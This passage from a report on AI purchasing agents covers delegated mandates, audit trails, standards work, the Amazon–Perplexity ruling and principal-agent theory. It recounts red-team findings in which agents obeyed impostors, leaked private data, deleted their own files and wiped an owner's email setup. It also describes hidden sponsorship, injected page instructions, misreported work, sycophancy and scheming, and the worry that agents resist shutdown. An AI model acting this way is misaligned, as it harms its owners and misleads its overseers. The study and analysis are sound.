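where ⊇ means "contains or equals". An agent in the middle can lower the amount, drop a supplier or shorten the period. It cannot raise the amount, add a supplier or extend the deadline.

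In many existing systems, only the server that issues the tokens enforces this rule, and the seller has to trust that it did. Reece wants the seller to be able to verify the rule from what the agent presents. Reece's draft is a list of requirements and prescribes no mechanism, but a chain of signed statements is one way to meet this one:

1. The firm signs a statement that gives the $5,000 mandate to whoever holds the supplies agent's private key.
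2. The supplies agent signs a statement that gives $500 with supplier A to whoever holds the comparison agent's private key, and attaches the firm's statement.
3. The comparison agent signs its order and attaches both statements.
4. Supplier A checks the signatures, confirms that each statement names the key that made the next signature, and checks that each set of limits fits inside the one before it.

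| Order from the comparison agent | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| $700 of labels from supplier A | Fails | The firm's mandate would cover it, but the comparison agent has only $500 |
| $300 of labels from supplier B | Fails | The comparison agent may buy only from supplier A |
| $450 of labels from supplier A on Saturday | Fails | The mandate ended on Friday |
| $450 of labels in the wrong size from supplier A, on Thursday | Passes | The amount, supplier and date are all within the limits |

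The same check would catch the supplies agent if it tried to pass on authority to spend $6,000, because supplier A could see that the firm had granted it only $5,000.

The rule would not catch every way of overspending, because it compares each step with the one before it and does not add up the branches. The supplies agent could give $500 to each of twenty sub-agents, and every chain would pass even though the sub-agents could spend $10,000 between them. A single sub-agent could also use its $500 twice unless supplier A kept a running total. Supplier A can do that for its own sales, but none of the three suppliers sees what the firm has spent with the other two. To enforce the $5,000 total, the firm would need a system that tracks every payment, such as a dedicated account.

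Quadri applies a similar one-way rule to company policy. A firm that installs his trust-scoring software can tighten the default risk weights but cannot relax them.

### Checking a chain from another organisation

Within one company, a central server can hold everybody's permissions. Supplier A, though, may never have dealt with the small firm or the company that runs the comparison agent, and it has no reason to trust either company's server. To check the chain, it has to obtain the firm's public key and confirm that the key belongs to the firm. Reece thinks shared infrastructure can solve the problem of obtaining keys. Whatever the mechanism, some initial act must still tie a key to a real organisation, which is the identity binding described in the previous section. But supplier A needs to rely on that act only once, because the firm can use its old key to vouch for each new one.

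Supplier A could also contact the firm's server before every sale to ask whether the mandate is still valid. This would slow down each order, and sales would stop whenever the server failed. If a private person's credentials came from an outside provider, that provider would also learn where and when the person's agent shopped. Reece therefore wants sellers to be able to check mandates using the documents the agent presents and a locally stored list of cancelled permissions.

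As with revoked credentials, an order can still go through between the cancellation and the seller's next update. Reece proposes a maximum age for the list, after which the seller must refuse orders. This limits how long a cancelled mandate stays usable, but a shorter limit brings back some of the dependence on other companies' servers.

The chain also has to keep the same principal throughout. The comparison agent works for many firms, and all of them may let it place orders with supplier A. If supplier A checks only that the agent may place orders, someone could trick the agent into charging the small firm for another customer's goods. Security researchers call an agent in this position a confused deputy. Supplier A also has to check that the agent's principal is entitled to use the account being charged. Giving the agent all of the principal's permissions would not solve this, because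 anyone who hijacked the agent would have them too.

A firm may want a person to decide on some actions at the last moment, for instance by requiring the office manager to approve any order above $400. Reece would put this requirement inside the mandate, so that no agent further down the chain could drop it. Each approval would cover one exact order and work only once. A seller that did not recognise the requirement would have to refuse the order. Reece accepts that the evidence shows only what the system committed to showing the approver, not what she understood.

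Reece finds no widely deployed mechanism that lets a seller verify a chain like this one offline and also supports cancellation and a joint record of what happened. Reece is one consultant, writing in a document that argues for new work on the subject, but Eichholtzer's ratings lend the finding some support.

### What a valid permission leaves out

The $450 order for labels in the wrong size passes every check. Reece deliberately leaves such cases aside, because limits on what an agent is authorized to do don't determine how well it does it.

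If the firm listed the exact product code in the mandate, supplier A could automatically reject an order for the wrong labels. But somebody at the firm would first have to find the right product, which is much of the work the firm wanted to hand over. A useful mandate leaves the agent some discretion, and checking orders against the mandate won't catch mistakes the agent makes within that discretion.

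An agent may also be able to bypass the mandate. If the supplies agent runs in a browser where the office manager is still logged in to supplier A, it could place the $700 order through her account. Supplier A would see an ordinary customer and not ask for the chain. Reece calls this ambient authority and concedes that the requirements do not deal with it. They establish that the permission an agent presents is valid, on the assumption that the agent has no other way to get the same goods. The firm has to block any other routes itself. Sellers could help by refusing agents that use a human's login, but they would first have to recognise them as agents.

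### Recording what happened

When the wrong labels arrive, the firm will want to know whose mistake it was. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the traveller ends up with a business-class ticket they cannot cancel. An ordinary log might show only that a payment went through. To claim a refund, the traveller needs to know which of the three agents made the mistake.

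Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that every participant record its own part, using four types of record:

| Record | What it captures | In the labels example |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, replies, approvals and refusals | The office manager asks for four-by-six-inch labels |
| Authorisation transition | Each change in what an agent may do | The firm grants the $5,000 mandate, which expires on Friday |
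| Delegation | Who gave authority to whom, and with what limits | The supplies agent gives the comparison agent $500 with supplier A |
| Action | What happened at the point where it took effect | The comparison agent orders $450 of labels |

The user's software records the conversation, and the agents record their actions and delegations. Supplier A separately records the request as received. Supplier A's record matters because the agent is under investigation, and Kühlewind and Birkholz design the system so that an auditor need not trust the agent.

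Shared identifiers link the records of a job. Every record carries the same trace number and identifies the event that led to it, the party that acted and the party it acted for. The agents pass these details along with their requests, so no central system needs to monitor the whole job.

An auditor investigating the labels would start with supplier A's record of the order and use the trace number to collect the matching records from the firm and the two agents' operators. The references lead from the order back to the delegation of $500 and then to the office manager's request. The auditor would also replay the authorisation transitions in sequence to establish what each agent was allowed to do at the time of the order.

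Such a record can show where a mistake came in. If the manager specified the size and the supplies agent left it out when it passed on the job, the supplies agent was at fault. If the size reached the comparison agent, that agent probably made the mistake. If the manager never mentioned a size, neither agent had much chance of getting it right. The record preserves what she typed, which is good evidence of what she wanted but may leave out something she took for granted.

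Kühlewind and Birkholz offer two ways to make an agent's records more reliable, attestation and transparency logs. Attestation provides evidence of where a record came from. In its weakest form, the agent signs its own records. In a stronger form, an outside verifier checks evidence from the computer about which software was running, and in what configuration, when the agent acted. A transparency log protects records after they are entered. Its operator can add entries but not rewrite them, and the log issues a receipt for each one, so nobody can later deny that a record existed or change it unnoticed. However, logging a false record preserves it without correcting it.

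The weak point of these records is their independence from the agent's operator. Kühlewind and Birkholz call for an auditing service that is separate from the agent, but they also let agents keep their own stores and swap records with each other, which they acknowledge requires more trust in the operator. Quadri's software takes the less independent approach, sealing its records with a secret key that the operator holds. The operator can use the key to detect tampering by others, but could also use it to forge a new history. Quadri plans to add outside notarisation.

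Kühlewind and Birkholz state that their design fails if a service refuses to record what happened or if all the operators collude. The design also works after the event, and they leave real-time enforcement out of scope. It would help the firm argue about the labels, but it would not prevent the order.

Detailed records can also reduce privacy. A trace that crosses company boundaries can reveal who took part in a job, roughly how large it was and how the parties divided it up. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest logging only a hash, a short fingerprint of the text, and replacing the chain with an opaque code when it leaves a company. Somebody then has to keep the text and the key to the code, and an auditor needs their cooperation.

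### The state of the standards

Both drafts come from individuals and have no formal standing at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. In May 2026, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) requested a meeting aimed at forming a working group on the subject. The proposers, who included a Microsoft engineer, expected about 100 people to attend. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, and the entry in the request history gives no reason.

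The IETF did discuss other work on agents. On 23 July it held a meeting in Vienna on forming a working group for agent communication protocols, according to the draft *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026). Kühlewind and Birkholz revised their draft in September, and Flanagan lists an AUDIT session among those held at the next IETF meeting, IETF 127 in San Francisco. Such a session can lead to a working group but does not create one.

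NIST is at an earlier stage. On 5 February 2026 it announced a concept paper on a possible project to apply existing identity standards to AI agents (NIST, 2026). Biometric Update reports that NIST received about 650 responses by email, most with dozens of pages attached. On the project's page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST offers a summary of the comments and invites further feedback on a rolling basis.

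Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity programme, said that standards are normally much more mature when NIST begins this kind of work. More respondents wanted to adapt existing standards than to replace them. NIST is looking first for baseline requirements for identifying agents, telling them from people and establishing that someone delegated authority to them. Galluzzo also warned that frequent requests for consent could wear people out.

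The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, has set up its own group on identity for people and agents and scheduled its first in-person meeting for the end of November. Until these efforts converge, some suppliers may be unable to interpret mandates that others can read.

### Whether a website must honour a valid mandate

Even a seller that can read and verify a mandate may not want to serve the agent. If the small firm lets its agent use its account with an online marketplace, the marketplace may object to any visitor that is not a person. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, call this the delegation gap. The account holder is allowed to do something by hand, but it is unsettled whether she may use software to do it.

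Platforms have legitimate reasons to refuse automated visitors, which add load, make fraud harder to spot and may expose other people's data. A ban also protects a platform's advertising and keeps rivals from coming between it and its customers. Zhang and Xu point out that the same ban can serve both purposes, and ask who should have the final say.

To illustrate their argument with invented numbers, suppose the small firm would have to spend $1,000 to set up its agent for the marketplace, and would then save $1,500 in staff time. If the marketplace can block agents whenever it likes, it can wait until the firm has spent the money and then demand half of the saving. The firm would get back only $750 of its $1,000, so it never sets up the agent. Economists call this a hold-up problem.

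If the firm had an unconditional right to use the agent, it would keep the whole $500 saving. If the agent's traffic and errors cost the marketplace and its other customers $600, the firm would still use the agent because it doesn't bear that cost, and everyone together would be $100 worse off.

Zhang and Xu prefer certified delegation, under which a platform may not refuse an agent merely for being automated if it meets a set standard, but may block one that fails. In the example, the standard might demand a $200 safeguard that prevents the $600 of harm. The firm would still gain $300 and nobody else would lose. Their proposed requirements include explicit authorisation, the ability to revoke it, and auditability, which mandates and audit records supply. Certified delegation would not protect an agent that exceeded its user's own permissions or evaded security checks.

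The argument depends heavily on who sets the standard. A platform that wrote it could make compliance so expensive that it effectively regained its veto, while agent companies would have reason to make it too lax. Zhang and Xu's simulations use assumed values and do not estimate the effects in any real dispute. Zhang and Xu also accept that the best rule varies, and that platform control looks better where a platform's main task is to protect identities and private relationships, as on a social network, than where most of the value comes from what the agent does for its user.

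A lawsuit between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity has tested part of this question in the United States. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for its user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products had no permission to use the Amazon store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use an identifier that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant.

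Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. It alleged security risks and covert access to customers' accounts. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to keep out agents because they "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising", as The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports. In March 2026 a district court barred Perplexity's Assistant from Amazon's site while the case continued.

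The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban on 4 August. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* explains that the decision depended on how the software works. Comet runs on the user's computer and exchanges data with Amazon from there. The Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to click, but those servers never contact Amazon's directly. According to Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*, Amazon argued that the Assistant's actions were Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers gave the instructions. The judges disagreed and held that it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers" (quoted in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026).

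Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). Amazon has since amended its complaint. At a hearing on 20 November, the district judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December the judge had cut parts of the amended suit but let Amazon pursue its claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

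In the August ruling, the judges decided, at a preliminary stage, who "accesses" a website under two computer-crime laws. The ruling does not create a right to shop through an agent, and websites can still try to keep agents out through their terms of service and technical barriers. The judges confined their decision to the facts before them, so an agent that ran on its maker's servers and contacted Amazon from there might be treated differently. The ruling also does not establish that the user must pay when an agent buys the wrong thing.

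Know-your-agent schemes ask agents to identify themselves, but identified agents are easier to block. A company that expects websites to block its agent therefore has a good reason to make it look like an ordinary browser. Websites that want agents to identify themselves may have to offer something in return, such as a promise to serve those with a valid mandate.

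## Which party counts as the principal

If a website accepts the supplies agent, the agent's credential and mandate both lead back to the small firm, so the firm is the obvious choice of principal. But the second premise of the accountability argument is that the named party also steers the agent, and the firm has little control over how the agent reads a web page, compares suppliers or responds to a message from a stranger.

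### Who steers the supplies agent

At least five parties shape the agent's conduct. The table assumes the provider runs the ordering product on its own servers and rents the model from the company that trained it.

| Party | What it can see | What it can change | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's trainer | The text that passes through its servers, if it also runs the model | How the model tends to read instructions, and what it refuses to do | All use by a customer that breaks its rules, but rarely one particular order |
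| The product's provider | The instructions, the pages the agent opened and each action it took | The standing instructions, the tools and the default settings | The agent, for one customer or for all of them |
| The small firm | Orders, invoices and whatever log the product displays | The mandate, the list of suppliers and the accounts the agent can reach | Future orders, by revoking the mandate or cancelling the card |
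| The office manager | Her own request and the agent's summary | The wording of the task | An order that the agent shows her first |
| The companies behind the websites and tools it reads | The requests that reach them | The listings, prices and rankings that the agent reads | Their own replies and sales |

The firm can end the arrangement in a minute by cancelling a card. But it usually can't read the standing instructions the provider wrote, and it may learn of a bad decision only from an invoice. The provider sees nearly every step but may not know which printer is in the office. The trainer's influence is the hardest for others to undo. If its model tends to treat product descriptions as accurate, every customer's agent has the same weakness.

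Some trainers openly claim a share of the authority. Anthropic, which trains the Claude models, has published a constitution for them that lists three kinds of "principals": Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and the end users. The Decoder explains that these are the parties whose instructions Claude should weigh, so the list doesn't settle who pays for the toner. According to Lawfare, the values in the constitution override any other instructions, including a user's. If the supplies agent ran on Claude, the product's provider would be the operator and the office manager would be the user. The firm, whose money the agent spends, would probably be represented only through them.

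### Shadow principals

The firm can read a published constitution, so it has more reason to worry about undisclosed influence. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term "shadow principals" for developers, platforms, advertisers and others whose aims an agent serves alongside its user's, or ahead of them, while the user wrongly believes they have "exclusive control" of the agent.

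Stocker and Lehr describe several ways this can happen. A company can build a preference into the model or product. Someone can manipulate the information the agent retrieves. Advertisers, who now pay websites for human attention, may move their budgets into AI development once agents do more of the browsing.

Suppose the company behind the comparison agent earns a commission from one wholesaler and ranks that wholesaler first whenever its price is close to the lowest. The firm pays £480 for cartridges it could have bought for £460. The order is within the mandate, so every check passes. The office manager sees only the ranking, so has no reason to suspect that the firm overpaid.

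There is some evidence that models will behave this way. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, cite a study by Wu and colleagues of 23 language models, most of which recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship from users. Some also promoted payday loans when given standing instructions to do so. The study did not measure how many companies give models a sponsor.

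Stocker and Lehr's essay is conceptual and contains no measurements of its own. Stocker and Lehr acknowledge that search engines and social media have long raised the same problem, but think agents make it worse because people hand over more of the decision. Users with enough skill, data and money can escape some of the influence by building or customising their own agents, but a small firm that buys a finished product can't.

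A hidden commission also differs from a provider's rule against buying recalled goods, although both limit what the agent will do for its user. The firm would probably accept the rule if it knew about it, but might well object to the commission.

### Divided loyalty

A legal agent acts under its principal's control. In American law, as Cheong and colleagues summarise it, the agent also owes the principal undivided loyalty, and may serve several principals only if all of them give informed consent.

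Cheong and colleagues argue that AI systems don't fit this role, partly because no single party has the necessary control. The trainer sets the model's weights, the host decides how to run it, the developer adds instructions and tools, and the user supplies the task. A human agent's employer can give orders, but the companies behind an AI agent also shape how it reasons. The user can't see or change most of what those companies have done.

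They also argue that an AI agent's loyalty can fail in two ways. The provider may put its own interests first, much as an estate agent might steer a buyer towards the house that pays a higher commission. Or an outsider may capture the agent. A human agent usually needs a bribe or some other advantage before helping the other side, but an AI agent may help without one because it can't verify who its legitimate user is, processes all text in the same way, and has been trained to follow instructions.

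An agent loyal only to its user would also bring dangers. If the office manager asked it to forge an invoice, most people would want the provider's rules to stop it from complying. Cheong and colleagues accept this, and warn that an agent that ignored such rules to serve its user could become an "AI henchman".

An earlier version of their argument, *Agents Aren't Agents*, shows through examples that the roles depend on who deployed the software. A traveller who tells an airline's own booking agent to find a cheap flight is only a customer, because the software acts for the airline. When a literary agency uses AI to pitch manuscripts, the author's legal agent is the agency, not the software. Likewise, if supplier A put an ordering assistant on its own website, the assistant would be acting for supplier A, even if the office manager typed exactly what she types to the supplies agent.

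In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) draw a parallel between research on value alignment, where a system must act on an incomplete statement of what people want, and the legal idea of implied authority, which covers what an agent may do without express permission. But they think computer scientists have paid too little attention to loyalty and to the third parties an agent deals with, and that this neglect can have unintended effects when agents shop.

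These arguments bear more on whether the agent serves the firm well than on whether a wholesaler can bill the firm. Human agents also have employers, sales targets and professional rules, and Cheong and colleagues concede that real agency relationships often involve organisations and sub-agents. The law treats each link as a separate pair of principal and agent. The wholesaler can treat the order as the firm's even if the software isn't a loyal legal agent. Divided loyalty is a stronger objection to the claim that naming the firm will reduce harm, because the firm can't correct a preference it doesn't know about.

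### When other people give the instructions

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, tested how well agents act in their owners' interests when other people can talk to them. They set up six agents with OpenClaw, the software that MJ Rathbun ran on. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account, persistent storage, and access to the chat service Discord. It could run commands on its machine and edit its own instruction files.

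Every agent had an owner, who configured it and could change or withdraw its permissions. Shapira and colleagues called anyone else who dealt with it a non-owner. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents, and the organisers encouraged them to try to break the systems. The paper describes eleven main cases, nearly all failures, and five more in which the agents resisted.

The agents carried out most requests from non-owners that did not look openly harmful, even when the owner had nothing to gain. One gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails with their senders and subjects, then the text of nine messages unrelated to that person. Another disclosed a Social Security number and bank details that the researchers had invented for its fictional owner. Cheong and colleagues merge these two cases when they describe 124 emails containing such details.

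Other failures gave outsiders more lasting control. One agent accepted an impostor as its owner, deleted its own memory and instruction files, and gave the impostor administrative access. Two other agents kept up a conversation for at least nine days at their owners' expense because a non-owner had asked them to.

In the first case, a non-owner asked an agent called Ash to keep a secret and later pressed it to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so, with the non-owner's approval, it wiped its local email setup and reported that the secret was gone. Ash's owner could no longer access the account through the agent and had to reinstall the software. The email was still in the mailbox at the email provider. The paper's discussion describes this as the deletion of the owner's entire mail server, which overstates what happened.

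The owner could still override the agent when he was paying attention. In another case, a researcher pressured Ash into agreeing to leave a chat server, and a single message from the owner reversed that agreement. Owners had less control over the provider's influence. An agent that used Kimi repeatedly stopped partway through answers on politically sensitive subjects, including the imprisonment of a Hong Kong publisher, and gave only an "unknown error". Its owner could not have removed that limit by writing better instructions.

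Shapira and colleagues attribute many of the failures to the lack of a "stakeholder model", a reliable representation of whom the agent serves, whom it is dealing with and whom it might affect. The agents tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently, most recently or most forcefully. The underlying problem is that a language model receives instructions and other information as one stream of text. An agent's files can name its owner, but the model can't verify from the text alone that a message came from that person.

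These cases show that such failures can happen, but not how often. The researchers were looking for weaknesses, and several of them failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. The agents also ran in an early setup that gave them unusually broad permissions. A product that only orders office supplies should have fewer ways to go wrong, though it would still have to read text written by strangers.

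A know-your-agent register would have traced the email damage to Ash's owner, who was also the person harmed. Shapira and colleagues list five parties who might be to blame, without choosing among them: the non-owner who made the request, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the framework's developers, and the company that trained the model.

### Three rules for choosing the principal

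The agent placed the £480 order for cartridges that don't fit the firm's printer because a supplier's web page misled it. The principal in this case could be whoever gave the instruction, whoever profits, or whoever could most easily have prevented the harm.

Under the instruction rule, the firm is the principal because the office manager asked for cartridges on its behalf. The rule's main advantage is that the supplier can apply it before the sale by checking the mandate. But the rule has to count only instructions from someone entitled to give them, or anyone who hijacked an agent would become its principal. If the supplier's page contained text instructing software to order a larger pack, and the agent did so, it would in a sense have followed the supplier's instruction, just as Ash followed a non-owner's.

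The rule can also be unfair to users. *Agents Aren't Agents* warns that AI companies can make users approve an agent's actions afterwards, which makes a harmful outcome look like the user's own decision. If the office manager clicks once to approve a list of thirty orders, the firm appears to have chosen the wrong cartridges, though she had little chance of spotting the mistake.

Under the profit rule, the most obvious candidate is the supplier, which made the sale. But the provider also collects a subscription, the comparison company may earn a commission, and the firm saves staff time. The rule helps identify shadow principals, since they usually want something from the agent's choices. But it can also single out a party that had no influence on the order, such as a competitor that gets the sale because the agent misread another supplier's page.

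The prevention rule requires comparing costs, and the figures here are invented. The supplier could have corrected its listing for £5 of staff time. The office manager could have checked the cartridges in ten minutes, at a cost of £4, but she didn't know which order would be wrong. She would have had to check all 20 orders each month, spending £960 a year to prevent one loss of £480. The provider could have built an automatic compatibility check for £20,000. For a single bad listing, the supplier's correction is the cheapest. If more than 4,000 listings had similar errors, the provider's check would cost less than correcting them one by one.

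The result therefore depends on what was wrong with the page:

| What misled the agent | Who gave the instruction | Who profits most directly | Who could most cheaply have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier listed the wrong printer models by mistake | The firm | The supplier | The supplier |
| The supplier added text to make software buy more | The firm, or the supplier if its text counts as an instruction | The supplier | The supplier, by leaving the text out |
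| The page showed an exception only in a picture, which the agent did not read | The firm | The supplier | Probably the provider, if many pages present information this way |

The rules give three different answers in the picture case because they suit different purposes. A supplier deciding whether to accept an order needs to know whom it can bill, and only the instruction rule reliably identifies that party in advance. A credential can record who granted a mandate, but not who could most easily have avoided a later mistake, which usually takes an investigation to establish.

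The prevention rule is better for reducing losses because it puts pressure on a party that can help prevent them. Cheong and colleagues similarly argue that liability should rest with whoever is best placed to manage the risk. The profit rule is most useful for deciding what companies must disclose, such as any payment that depends on which supplier an agent chooses.

Know-your-agent frameworks are therefore right to name the party that granted the mandate, as long as nobody treats the name as proof that this party caused the harm. In the cartridge example, the firm controls the agent's purpose and spending but has little control over how the agent interprets the page, so the second premise is only partly true of the firm.

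### Naming several principals

A framework could instead name several principals and make each responsible for a defined part of the agent's conduct. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes that the language model be responsible for accepting a prompt and responding to it, the company that integrates the model into an agent for acting on the response, and the agent's owner for the outcome ultimately. Because the model has no money, giving it a share of the responsibility won't help a victim unless the trainer answers for that share.

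Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that effective governance requires allocating liability among those who design, operate and use agents. Cheong and colleagues cite two laws as precedents for giving related parties different duties. The US Investment Advisers Act of 1940 coordinates the responsibilities of advisers, broker-dealers and custodians, and the EU AI Act gives separate obligations to providers, deployers and distributors.

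For the supplies agent, the division might look like this:

- the trainer answers for whether the model behaves as its documentation describes;
- the provider answers for the standing instructions, the tools and any undisclosed commissions;
- the firm answers for the mandate and for the accounts it connected;
- the supplier answers for the accuracy of its page;
- the comparison company answers for its ranking.

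One objection is that each party can blame the others. In the picture case, the firm might ask the provider for its £480 back. The provider could blame the model for missing the picture. The trainer could reply that the provider had switched off image reading to save money, and the supplier could point out that the exception was on the page. Hiring an expert to settle the dispute could easily cost more than the cartridges.

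Cheong and colleagues write that without internal logs, outsiders can't tell whether a harmful result came from careless testing, a risk that a company knowingly took, or a reasonable trade-off. Making everyone liable would also penalise companies that had little practical control. In *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026) ask who will decide how to divide responsibility when powerful companies are negotiating. They warn that accountability may disappear in practice even while it remains technically possible to attribute actions.

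A partial answer is to name one party that outsiders can hold responsible, and to divide responsibility among the parties involved separately. A wholesaler that had described its goods correctly could bill the firm without waiting for the technology companies to resolve their dispute. The firm could then claim against whichever party had failed to do its part. It would need records of what the agent did and of what Cheong and colleagues call conflicts, occasions when a provider's rules or incentives overrode the user's goals.

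This arrangement protects the wholesaler better than it protects the firm. The provider holds most of the records the firm would need, and its terms of service may limit any claim. Unless the provider has to disclose those records, the firm may end up paying for mistakes it can't trace to anyone else.

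## Principal-agent problems that remain once the principal is named

When a small firm uses an AI agent to order supplies, identifying the firm as the principal lets the wholesaler know whom to bill. The firm still has to get good work from the agent, and identifying the principal helps much less with that. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, which arises when one party delegates a task to another who knows things the first party doesn't and may want something different. They developed the theory for people, and parts of it fit software badly.

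### Hidden information, hidden action and agency costs

Hidden information causes problems before the work starts. A job applicant knows more about their own competence than the employer does, and the provider of an ordering agent knows more about the agent's test results than a firm that has only watched a demonstration. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, call this problem by its usual name, adverse selection.

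Suppose a reliable ordering agent is worth $100 a month to the firm, an unreliable one is worth $20, and half of the products on sale are reliable. A firm that can't tell them apart will pay at most $60. If a reliable product costs $70 a month to supply, its provider will leave the market, and the firm will have only unreliable ones to choose from. The economist George Akerlof described this kind of market failure in 1970.

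Sellers of good products can respond with signals, such as the credentials, warranties and performance histories that Gabison and Xian list. A signal works only if it is harder for a bad seller to produce than for a good one. A refund guarantee meets this test because the seller pays out more when the product keeps failing. But an identity provider will verify a firm with a bad agent as readily as a firm with a good one, so a know-your-agent credential does not signal the agent's quality.

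Hidden action, or moral hazard, arises after the work has started. The principal sees the result but not the care that went into it, and the agent may take risks because somebody else bears most of the consequences. For example, an agent buying supplies might report that it compared twelve suppliers when it had opened only two pages. The invoice would show the price but not how many suppliers the agent had compared.

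Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, defined a measure of what such problems cost. They were studying companies with outside shareholders and lenders, but other scholars have since applied their concept of agency costs to many kinds of delegation. TheoryHub's *agency costs*, an entry in an online reference work on academic theories, gives the definition:

agency costs = monitoring + bonding + residual loss

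Monitoring is what the principal spends on watching the agent, such as the office manager's time. Bonding is what the agent spends on assuring the principal that it will behave well. The supplies agent has no money, so its provider would have to pay for an outside test or a guarantee, and would probably recover the cost through the subscription. Residual loss is what the principal still loses because its interests and the agent's diverge. An AI agent can also lose the principal's money through mistakes, so it makes sense to count those losses too.

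The firm's best policy is to keep the sum of its prevention spending and its losses low, which usually means tolerating some bad orders. Spending $400 to prevent $100 of losses would leave it worse off than doing nothing.

### Why the usual remedies may fail on AI agents

Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* applies this theory, together with the law of agency, to AI agents. It concentrates on information, discretion and loyalty.

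A human agent has a legal duty to tell the principal relevant facts, including the agent's own breaches. It is hard to say what an AI agent "knows", and Kolt considers it an open scientific question whether such systems accurately report what they know. The firm therefore can't rely on the supplies agent to admit that it opened only two pages.

The problem of discretion comes from instructions that leave things out. Kolt's example is a test proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, in which an agent gets $100,000 and instructions to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months. The instructions don't specify which platform to use, what to sell or how to treat customers. Kolt also cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns that when people leave something they care about out of an objective, the system often pushes that thing to an extreme. If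 the office manager asked only for the lowest price per sheet, the supplies agent might order three years' worth of paper. An agent unsure what she wanted could ask, but every question would take some of the time the firm hoped to save.

The legal duty of loyalty forbids human agents to profit secretly from the principal's business, help the other side, compete with the principal or misuse its confidential information. Kolt finds limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own, but an agent with no such interests can still serve a shadow principal. One company might also supply the agents on both sides of a sale. If the supplies agent's provider also sold a negotiating agent to supplier A, the provider would be serving both a buyer who wanted a low price and a seller who wanted a high one. Kolt suggests a possible rule under which an agent would be presumed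 disloyal unless it explained how its actions served the user.

Principals usually respond to these problems with incentives, monitoring and enforcement, but Kolt doubts that any of them will work as well on AI agents as on human ones.

Financial incentives such as bonuses don't work on AI agents because software doesn't benefit from money. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who write that "robots don't necessarily care about money". Programming an agent to want money would create the conflict of interest that a bonus is supposed to reduce. Kolt adds that AI agents often fail through lack of competence, whereas principal-agent theory mostly concerns people who could do better but don't want to. For example, a bonus would not help the supplies agent understand an exception that appears only in a picture.

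Research cited by Gabison and Xian provides some evidence against Kolt's argument, since promising a language model a tip improved its performance. But a promise that works without anyone paying is more like a well-worded instruction than a wage, and it leaves the agent with nothing to lose. A better reply to Kolt is that providers do care about money, so the firm could negotiate a contract that cut the provider's fee for every wrong order, if it had enough bargaining power. Kolt's argument shows that incentives have to reach the companies and people behind an agent, which is consistent with his support for liability.

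Monitoring is expensive, and the principal may lack the skill to judge the work. Kolt quotes three law professors who call it circular to ask people to check systems that are supposed to outperform people. Another AI agent could do the checking more cheaply, but it could fail in similar ways, and people might trust the two agents together more than either deserved. Somebody also has to act on the problems that monitoring finds.

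Kolt acknowledges that software has some advantages here. It can record its actions automatically, and its developers can read the intermediate reasoning it writes, although that reasoning may not reflect what produced a decision. Researchers can also run experiments on AI agents that they could not run on employees.

Enforcement against people relies on dismissal, legal penalties and disgrace. A fine or a prison sentence deters only someone who values money or freedom. Dismissal is easier to apply to AI agents, since the firm can switch the supplies agent off and order toner by hand. A business that depended on its agents would find this much harder, and some researchers worry that highly capable agents might resist being shut down.

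Kolt's article is a legal and economic analysis and doesn't test any of these remedies. Its strongest argument is against punishing software. Its argument about monitoring is weaker, because the firm could learn far more from an agent's logs than it would normally learn about an employee's working day.

### What supervision requires

Logs help only if somebody can interpret them. Gabison and Xian write that an AI agent's design must let the principal observe and understand what the agent is doing. To correct the agent's incentives, the principal must also work out what it responds to, or assume that it responds as a person would.

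Much of what the principal learns comes from the agent itself. Gabison and Xian list four kinds of behaviour that can make this information unreliable:

- sycophancy, where the system tells people what they want to hear;
- manipulation, where it influences them against their own interests;
- deception, where it gives them false beliefs;
- scheming, where it appears to cooperate while pursuing a different aim.

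Sycophancy is probably the most mundane risk for the small firm. If the office manager asks, "These are the cheapest, aren't they?", the agent may simply agree.

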